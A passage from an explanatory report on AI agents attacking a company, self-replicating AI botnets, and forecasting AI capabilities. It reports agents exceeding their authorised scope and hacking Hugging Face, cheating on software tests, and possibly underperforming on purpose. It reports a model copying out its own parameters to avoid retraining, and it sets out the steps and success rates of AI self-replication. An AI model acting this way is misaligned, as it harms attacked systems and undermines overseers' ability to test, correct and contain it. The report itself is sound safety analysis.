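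More recent evidence is less encouraging. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). "Not reliably" could mean one failure in ten runs or one in ten thousand, but OpenAI evidently thought the failures serious enough to hold back a product, two months after it had seen the danger in the Hugging Face attack.

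Agents also broke rules during ordinary tasks, so the conduct does not come only from asking them to hack with their safeguards off. OpenAI's agents did so while filling in a spreadsheet and publishing a post, and Anthropic's did so while rewriting a program. Anthropic based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployment, so the problem is not confined to laboratories. In each case, the agents faced an obstacle, such as a missing file, a missing feature or a rival. OpenAI also found that probing was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or faulty. Customers' tasks run into such obstacles all the time, so it would be valuable to know how often agents in commercial use respond by breaking rules.

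An agent that breaks rules only for points should stop when there are no more points to win. The agents that sacrificed their own tasks did not stop, but they were still helping others to score, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate. A cleaner test would be to tell agents halfway through that their scores were final and then watch what they did. If they carried on, that would suggest a habit or goal that no longer depended on the score, and correcting the scoring alone would not remove it. Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

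On present evidence, the agents' behavior is best described as misaligned, the most likely source of the misalignment is training, and weak containment allowed it to become an attack on another company. The evidence is strongest for the July break-in. The WorkOS case could still turn out to be mostly a containment failure.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the break-in a "rogue AI incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put "rogue" in quotation marks when he asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records. The Indian Express (2026), which quotes him, asks whether the agents went rogue and answers "Not necessarily", because taking an unintended shortcut to an assigned goal is different from independently deciding to attack someone. Some researchers object to the word itself, saying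 it treats software as if it were a person.

The July agents were rogue in one familiar sense. A rogue trader makes trades that the bank has forbidden, often to increase profits or hide a loss, and has no wish to ruin the bank. Having been asked to make profits is no defence. The agents similarly pursued a goal that people had set, by means they knew were out of bounds.

But "rogue" also suggests a machine with its own agenda that has permanently escaped human control. There is no good evidence of such an agenda, and OpenAI stopped the agents once it realised what they were doing. The word is wrong for the agent that attacked Perplexity, which was following its operator's orders. "Unauthorised" is more accurate for the July attack, because it describes what the agents did without guessing at their motives.

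Using a milder word than "rogue" need not make the attack seem less serious. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence, while a reader commenting on a reposted copy of her article suggested that the system was just "trying very hard to complete the task". These views are compatible. The greater risk with "rogue" is that it puts all the blame on the agents. Investigators of a rogue trader also ask why the bank did not stop him sooner. Two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff let an earlier run of the same test continue after an alert.

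## Could an AI take over the internet, or keep hold of part of it?

There is fairly good evidence that an AI could soon keep hold of some neglected parts of the internet, but very little that it could take over all of it. The boldest forecast is still Dario Amodei's. On 12 September 2026, he warned that a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six to twelve months, or by some time between March and September 2027, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sabin notes that he gave few specifics and seemed to be extrapolating from the investigations of the Hugging Face break-in.

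A month later, two researchers at his company, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, published a more detailed case. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, it appeared to be the first attempt to explain how such a botnet might arise. A persistent AI botnet would have to do four things:

1. Break into enough devices.
2. Install a working copy of a model on them.
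3. Find enough computing power to run the copies.
4. Replace copies at least as fast as people remove them.

Ordinary botnets manage the first and last with small programs that run on almost any device. An AI would also have to manage the other two, because a model is large and needs a lot of computing power. Failing at any of the four would stop the botnet, but a more capable model would probably be better at all of them.

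### Breaking in

AI agents have already broken into real companies, but controlled tests give a better idea of how far they can get. The UK's AISI has a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, according to AI Learning Hub's *Anthropic's Claude Just Became the First AI to Autonomously Hack*. If an agent got each step right 90 per cent of the time and couldn't retry, it would finish only about 3 per cent of its runs. But success in one simulation doesn't show how many real networks the model could enter, and success on an office network is weak evidence that it could take over the control equipment in a power station.

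Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether an AI could keep breaking into machines as it spread. Their worm uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine, whereas older worms carried a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. After a week without human help, it had gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network.

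Individual attacks failed more often than that figure suggests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts the chance of a complete attack at about 37 per cent, because the worm found a weakness about 80 per cent of the time, exploited it 53 per cent of the time and then copied itself 88 per cent of the time. The worm did better over a week because its copies retried machines that had resisted earlier attempts. But if each attempt had had an independent 37 per cent chance of success, three attempts per machine would have been enough to reach 75 per cent of the network, so some machines were probably beyond the worm's ability however often it tried.

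The worm also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. This is worrying because organisations are often slow to install fixes. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused worldwide disruption by exploiting a flaw even though a fix had been available for months.

However, Guan and colleagues had planted common weaknesses in the machines and given the model tools made for the job. They also chose not to make the worm hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to catch.

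The computer scientist Vishal Misra doubts that any attack could work everywhere. The internet connects billions of devices through millions of routers, from different manufacturers and with different operating systems. "That diversity is a defense," he told CBS News. But an adaptive worm weakens this defence, because variety is most useful against an attack that works on only one kind of machine.

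Michael Bailey, who has studied worms at Georgia Tech and elsewhere since the early 2000s, points out in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that botnets could already run on different types of chip ten years ago. Their makers had to adapt the program to each new type, and AI could take over that work. But he expects misbehaving agents to have "a hard time" against well-secured devices. Misra's objection is therefore still a strong reason to doubt that an AI could take over the entire internet, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a botnet could spread among badly secured machines of many kinds.

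### Copying a working model

An intruder can steal data as soon as it breaks into a machine, but an AI that is spreading must also copy over a model's parameters and the software that lets the model act as an agent, then get everything running. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working model there, and they counted a run as a success when the new copy answered requests.

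| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control | Transferred the model | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

The success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent between models released nine months apart. Opus 4, the earlier of the two, had already gained full control every time but usually failed to transfer the model, so none of the improvement came from better hacking. Setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine is ordinary technical work, so developers who make their models better at such work may also make them better at replicating.

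The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. This makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused 4 times in 40, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 46 times in 82, and counting those runs would lower its success rate from 33 to 15 per cent. The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have, and the researchers told the agent where to find it.

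The Claude and GPT agents installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of copying themselves, because the Claude and GPT parameters are private. When Qwen attempted the whole task, it succeeded in only 19 per cent of runs. A botnet started by Opus 4.6 would therefore consist of agents much less capable than Opus itself, unless Opus also stole its own parameters from Anthropic.

The Qwen models copied themselves, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. This happened once, on prepared machines, so it shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. In other tests, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell to 9 per cent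 on the second machine and 6 per cent on the third, where the flaws were different. At 9 per cent, a copy would need about 11 attempts on average to produce one successor, which is a serious handicap only if someone notices the failed attempts.

Anthropic's October study tested replication on much cheaper hardware. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight test devices in four of five trials. But the devices were simulated, and Zhou and Freeman had made them trivial to break into. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the result as an "upper bound on real-world success." GLM-5.2 is also far too large for such devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each one. Bailey calls "self-replicating" a misnomer because GLM-5.2 never copied itself.

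Models small enough that they might run on cheap devices could do many of the steps separately but struggled to complete the sequence. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware. In volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, its success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when each generation left notes for the next about what had worked. Such notes could help a botnet improve without retraining its model.

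An agent might spread without copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that some agents consist of a few text files and a program that sends questions to a model running elsewhere. These agents can spread by copying the files, which is far easier than copying many gigabytes of parameters. But they depend more on outside services, and a company that runs the model could cut them off.

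### Finding enough computing power

The shortage of computing power is one of the main reasons experts doubt Amodei's forecast. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CBS News that a large-scale takeover would require advanced chips, which are scarce, and that an AI would need human help to get many more of them. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas thinks criminals face the same limit.

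Anthropic's team tried to get around this by splitting a model across many weak devices. They bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and ran one copy of Google's Gemma 4 26B across all of them. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-word email would take about 17 minutes. According to the study, setting up a model on new devices takes 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one.

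More devices would not make this system powerful. Kimwolf, a conventional botnet, hijacked about two million devices, many of them cheap television boxes. Anthropic estimates that a botnet of similar size could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but that its total computing power would equal at most about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two of these chips, so 40 would cost $100 to $160 an hour. Anyone who only wanted computing power would do better to rent it than to hijack two million devices.

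Thickstun's objection is therefore strong against a highly capable AI that runs on household gadgets, but weaker against a botnet that needs only a little intelligence. Guan and colleagues' worm ran its model on hijacked machines with powerful graphics chips, and copies of the worm on simpler devices used the model remotely. But Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable chips, are open to the internet and have a flaw that current open-weight models can exploit.

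Rob Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, sees the need for computing power as "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Companies that sell access to their models can watch for attacks and cut off the attackers. Attackers who use open-weight models avoid this supervision but have to pay for the computing power. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm can steal the computing power too, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra. That works only where there is suitable hardware to steal. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2, for example, runs without a commercial provider and that users can remove its safety controls. But the model still needs a large server.

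An AI's size can also make its copying easier to detect. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and moving that much data across a company's network would probably look suspicious. However, companies that work with AI move large models all the time, and they are also the most likely to have the chips that the agent needs. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins says that it is not currently feasible for something as powerful as Mythos to replicate.

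### Surviving removal

A botnet persists if it gains devices at least as fast as it loses them. Suppose one starts with 15 devices and doubles every three days. It would reach a million devices after about 16 doublings, or 48 days. The three-day doubling time is only an assumption, but Anthropic also expects an AI botnet on cheap devices to double in a matter of days.

If the number of devices doubles every *T* days, it grows at a continuous rate of

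*g* = ln 2 / *T*.

With *T* = 3, *g* is about 0.23, so removing devices steadily throughout the day at a rate of about 23 per cent a day stops the growth. A single clean-up at the end of each day would have to remove about 21 per cent of the devices.

The Mirai botnet, which hijacked cameras, routers and other devices in 2016, offers a comparison. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that internet providers cleared 92 per cent of the botnet in 14 days by isolating infected networks. That is equivalent to about 18 per cent a day.

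| Doubling time | Time to grow from 15 devices to a million | Removal rate that stops growth | Result if people remove 18% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 days | 69% a day | A million after about 22 days |
| 3 days | 48 days | 23% a day | A million after about seven months |
| 6 days | 96 days | 12% a day | The botnet shrinks |
| 14 days | About seven months | 5% a day | The botnet shrinks |

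At Mirai's removal rate, a doubling time of just under four days separates botnets that grow from those that shrink. The larger model takes three to six days for set-up alone, so a botnet that used it would probably shrink. The smaller model takes 28 to 51 hours, so a botnet that used it might survive if the model could also complete the other steps.

The calculation overstates the botnet's growth in some ways, because it assumes that vulnerable devices never run out and that every copy produces a successor on schedule. If each copy succeeded in only half of its three-day attempts, the doubling time would rise to about five days, and the botnet would shrink if its copies were removed as quickly as Mirai's were.

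However, removal starts only when someone notices the infection. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, long enough for a botnet that doubles every three days to grow tenfold. Home users may never notice. Millions of cheap television boxes already relay strangers' internet traffic without their owners' knowledge, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs. Anthropic's researchers also expect AI botnets to adapt to defensive measures, which Mirai could not do without its makers' help.

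Defenders have sometimes stopped a botnet by taking over the central computers that controlled it. Guan and colleagues' worm has no central computers, because every hijacked machine with a suitable chip can run its own copy of the model. But simpler devices still depend on those machines for instructions, so removing one machine could cut off many devices, at least for a while. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to have a similar weakness, because he thinks it would install a small coordinating program on most devices and send that program instructions from elsewhere in the network.

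### Would an agent spread without being told to?

In the replication experiments, people had told the agents to spread. Air and colleagues measured only whether an AI can replicate if it tries (*capability*), not whether it tries (*propensity*). They report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

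Some models try to copy themselves when circumstances push them towards it. Air and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of computers. In another experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied its parameters out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after further training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training.

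Operational pressure matters most for an AI without malice, because extra copies could help it do its job. An agent that must keep a ticket website running might copy itself onto a neighbour's server if it were short of computing power. It would have much less reason to keep spreading once demand fell, unless its instruction had no end point.

A person could also start a replicating AI on purpose and then lose control of it, as Robert Morris did with his worm. An AI might be harder to stop than the worm was, because instructions for stopping a fixed program might not work for long against one that rewrites its methods. Air and colleagues think it would be easier for a person to release an AI deliberately than for an AI to escape by itself, because a rogue frontier model would have to steal or recreate its parameters and then find hardware powerful enough to run them.

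### Is Anthropic's warning exaggerated?

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's October study. He said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear but calls it "a completely open question" whether they will have the form and consequences Anthropic describes. He thinks AI will change the economics of attack and defence without doing anything fundamentally new.

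Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI, and it filed to sell shares to the public soon after it published the study. But Zhou and Freeman were fairly open about the study's limits. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," they wrote, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, thinks AI companies are more likely to be worried about one another's recklessness than seeking publicity. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver accepts that the conditions were artificial but finds it worrying that an AI worm could improvise ways to hijack devices.

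The study's most testable claim is that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small models that carry their own parameters will follow soon after, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic calls this a rough projection.

Whether Anthropic's projection is coming true depends on what counts as replication. On a loose definition, a small model had replicated before Anthropic made it. In May, Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the study's limit of 30 billion parameters, broke into a machine and copied itself, and the copy did the same. But the model ran on a server chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and its targets had similar chips. On a stricter definition, a model would have to break into realistic devices and complete the whole cycle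 on hardware like a television box. Anthropic's October results fell well short of that, because the small models could not reliably finish the sequence even after the researchers made the break-in trivial.

Canal said he would have started to worry in the summer of 2027, though he said Anthropic may know more than he does about the latest research. Even if the projection comes true on time, it will fulfil only part of Amodei's forecast, because a model that can copy itself among badly secured gadgets is far less capable than one that can take over the internet and keep it. Anthropic has suggested that replicators might break into data centres to find more powerful chips and so grow much faster, but its experiments did not demonstrate this.

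Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes two possibilities from the study: a slow "digital slime mold" that lives on insecure devices, and a powerful model that rapidly breaks into data centres. The October evidence supports the first much better than the second. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the study as a hypothetical rather than a prediction, and says the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed."

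### How much damage could partial control do?

The Mirai botnet consisted only of everyday devices such as routers and cameras. In 2016 its operators aimed a flood of traffic at Sony's PlayStation Network and also hit Dyn, a company that helped direct internet users to the websites they wanted. Amazon, GitHub, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter became unreachable for many people in the United States and parts of Europe. The attackers did not need to break into any of those websites, and their botnet had no intelligence of its own. A slow AI botnet could therefore be dangerous even if its models were poor, because sending junk traffic takes little thought.

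In July 2024, a faulty software update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. No attacker was involved. Microsoft estimated that the update affected less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but many important organisations were using the same software.

This is the best reply to Misra's argument about diversity, because thousands of organisations can depend on a single supplier even if the internet's routers may come from many manufacturers. Rahul Madduluri, who co-founded the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. In AISI's July exercise, the agent that offered malicious code to an open-source project was trying something similar on a small scale. The comparison with CrowdStrike is limited,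 though, because a crashed computer can't be controlled, and a failure that everyone notices at once is likely to get a quick response. An intruder who wanted to keep control would have to avoid such disruption.

A regional disaster might require even less. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that agents could paralyse the whole internet, but he thinks they could cut off a region by hacking a power station or using an authorised person's login to shut it down.

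Past attacks also give a sense of how extreme Amodei's damage estimate is. Sony put its loss from the 2016 attack at about $2.7 million in net revenue. WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. To cause even $200 billion in damage, an AI botnet would have to do about twenty times as much as NotPetya. But if an agent that was only trying to finish its work did as much damage as NotPetya, the accident would still be among the most expensive in the history of computing.

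## How well can the abilities of a growing AI be predicted?

Amodei's warning of a takeover within six to twelve months and Anthropic's projection about self-replicating models both rely on predicting what future models will be able to do. Whether that is possible depends on what one is trying to predict.

| What someone predicts | Example | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in training | How well will the next model guess the next word of a text? | The size of the model and the amount of training text |
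| Score on a known test | How many of 1,000 maths problems will it solve? | How small errors turn into wrong answers |
| Date of a particular ability | When will an agent first keep a botnet running by itself? | How fast developers will improve models and tools, and which skills the job takes |
| Conduct | Will an agent with that ability use it when its task turns out to be impossible? | What habits it learned in training, and what situation it will meet |

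Developers predict training error well. Each row below it depends on something that training error leaves out.

### From training error to test scores

A language model learns by guessing the next word in enormous amounts of text, and its *loss* measures its average error. Loss falls so regularly as models grow that developers forecast it with equations called *scaling laws*. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the usual one is still the form that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022:

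*L*(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the amount of text it trains on. The error *e* remains no matter how large *N* and *D* become, and developers estimate the other constants from small, cheap models. If α is 0.3, for example, using ten times as many parameters halves the error in the second term. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it.

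But loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one word in 100,000 concerns breaking into computers. If a model halved its loss on those words and improved nowhere else, its overall loss would fall by about 0.0005 per cent, which is too little to notice.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that lower loss does not always improve results on a particular task, and that scores on most tasks follow no predictable law. Some scores rose and then fell, some showed no trend, and others jumped. The evidence came from only two earlier projects, and better measurement methods might improve the forecasts.

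### Do abilities appear without warning?

Researchers had been arguing about such jumps since 2022. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that a model's loss could be predictable while its particular abilities were not. In three-digit addition, for example, the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than one sum in ten right, while the version with 175 billion got about four in five right.

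Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities *emergent*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they meant abilities, such as reasoning in several steps, that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. If they were right, tests on a small model might give no hint of what a larger one could do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that abilities might seem to appear suddenly because of how tests are scored. Many tests give no credit for a nearly perfect answer. The same models improved steadily on smoother measures, such as the probability that a model assigns to each correct word.

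For example, if a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, completes the task with probability *p*^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Completes 10 steps | Completes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 0.80 | 11% | Almost never |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
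| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 0.50 to 0.80 hardly changes its score on the ten-step task, but the much smaller improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the score by 55 points. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly, though they could have predicted it by measuring the individual steps.

The all-or-nothing rule sometimes matches the real task, though. A thief who needs ten steps to move money out of a bank gets nothing for completing nine. A rise in the thief's chance of success from 35 to 90 per cent therefore matters to the bank, even if the thief's skill at each step improved gradually.

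The software around a model can cause the same change just as suddenly. Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90 per cent of the time and notices every failure. If the software lets it retry a failed step once, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, so its reliability per step rises to 99 per cent. Its success rate on the whole task rises from 35 to 90 per cent without any change to the model.

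### Forecasting from a row of zeros

A model that gets each step right half the time completes the ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 attempts. A developer who tests several small models this way gets only zeros, with no trend to extend to larger models.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got round this by helping the models. They showed a model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their law is

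accuracy = σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃),

where *C* is the logarithm of the computing power used in training, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. The researchers estimated the constants from small models that had received help, and then set *H* to zero to forecast how a larger model would do alone.

A new method predicted a large model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 per cent, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The prediction from an ordinary scaling law based on the same small models was 13 points too low. Across three tests and several families of models, the new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

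This is good evidence against the idea that a large model's test scores are unpredictable in principle. But the method needs a test and usually a worked solution, and nobody has a worked solution for keeping control of a million television boxes. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect the method to work for long tasks done by agents, but they have shown it only for mathematics and exam questions. It also predicts a score from an amount of computing power, so predicting a date requires guessing when a company will use that much.

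### Britain's cyber trend

Forecasters usually predict dates by plotting past progress against time and extending the line. Many plot a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a set of hacking tasks and a reliability of 80 per cent. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

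In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied.

Revisions of this size can move a forecast by more than a year. Going from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour ones takes about five doublings. Starting from Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the slower trend reaches eight-hour tasks around the end of 2028 and the faster one in August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

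Six tasks are too few to tell how much further Mythos Preview could go, and AISI never offered its curve as a prediction. The February estimate had looked solid because leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but that check shows only how well the line fits the models used to draw it. The next model may not follow the line. AISI also says the trend does not show when AI will reach a particular threshold or how it would perform against real systems with defenders.

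### METR at the top of its scale

METR, which helped to investigate the July attack, produces the best-known time horizons. Its tasks are mostly software engineering, and its headline figures are for a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year.

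To measure a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that the recent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. The human times that define the scale are also uncertain for the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

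Cheating made the problem worse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's time horizon was anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated its attempts to cheat. METR trusts neither figure. At a doubling time of four months, the gap between them amounts to about a year and a half of progress.

Even knowing a model's exact horizon would help little in predicting any one ability. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only its horizon could not have predicted which of these groups a given break-in would fall into.

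METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities are getting harder to measure. When the new tasks required models to design new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

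### Forecasts that were too low, and too high

Some well-informed people have underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That was still below her forecast, but nearly ten months of the year remained.

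Forecasters may also have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He may have been only slightly wrong, since METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate.

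Other forecasts have predicted much faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with AI companies' records of their own research. He calculates that AI completes 80 per cent of real tasks only when they would take a person no more than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

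The same company's data look more impressive at a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 35 per cent for launching them.

How reliable an AI needs to be depends on the task. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate does not measure reliability, and few people would accept that rate from an accountant. An intruder can manage with a lower rate, because one success may be enough. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success, if failures don't hinder later attempts. On a defended network, however, a failed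 attempt might alert the owner, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that mistakes in METR's tasks rarely carry a penalty.

If AI improved as quickly at real work as on tests, even a 33-fold gap would close after about five doublings, which would take about 20 months at four months each. Naam argues that AI is improving much more slowly at real work. If he is right, abilities that depend on long, messy work could arrive years later than the test results suggest.

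### Abilities that tests miss

Some surprises happen because earlier tests missed an ability the model already had, often because the tester gave it too few resources, such as tokens. AISI limits its hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. When it removes the limit, the best models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. In its larger simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably keep improving with more.

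Developers also keep changing models after the first tests, so people who track only the names of new models can miss improvements. A later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Sometimes no suitable test exists for predicting an ability. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have forecast the 2015 scores, but could not have guessed that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. AI's progress at writing software may be an equally poor guide to when it will be able to hide from a network's owner.

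A model might also recognise a test and do worse than it could on purpose. This is hard to rule out, because a model that hides an ability gets the same score as one that lacks it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an attempt to check GPT-5 for this by having an AI review its written reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and information from OpenAI made METR somewhat more confident. Like the evidence about the July agents' motives, this check depends on the written reasoning being honest.

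Recognizing a test can affect how an AI agent behaves as well as how it scores. In October, some agents could tell a copy of Epoch AI's website from the real one. An agent that can do this could behave well only on the copy.

### Predicting what an agent will do

The AI behavior in the July attack was partly foreseeable. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model had looked for hidden tests and answers instead of solving its tasks. Fifteen days later, copies of it joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly looking for information about the scorer or solutions.

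Anyone who read METR's summary could have expected more cheating of this kind, but could hardly have predicted that about 700 agents would cooperate in an attack on another company, or that a research model would do most of the damage. METR had taken some comfort from how obvious the cheating was, since this suggested that people would also catch more serious problems. But OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack.

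METR also warned that the wording of instructions and other features of a test can change how often a model cheats. A cheating rate measured in one setting is therefore weak evidence of the rate in another. Even a reliable forecast of a model's abilities would not be enough to predict how it will behave.

### Which kinds of unpredictability are real?

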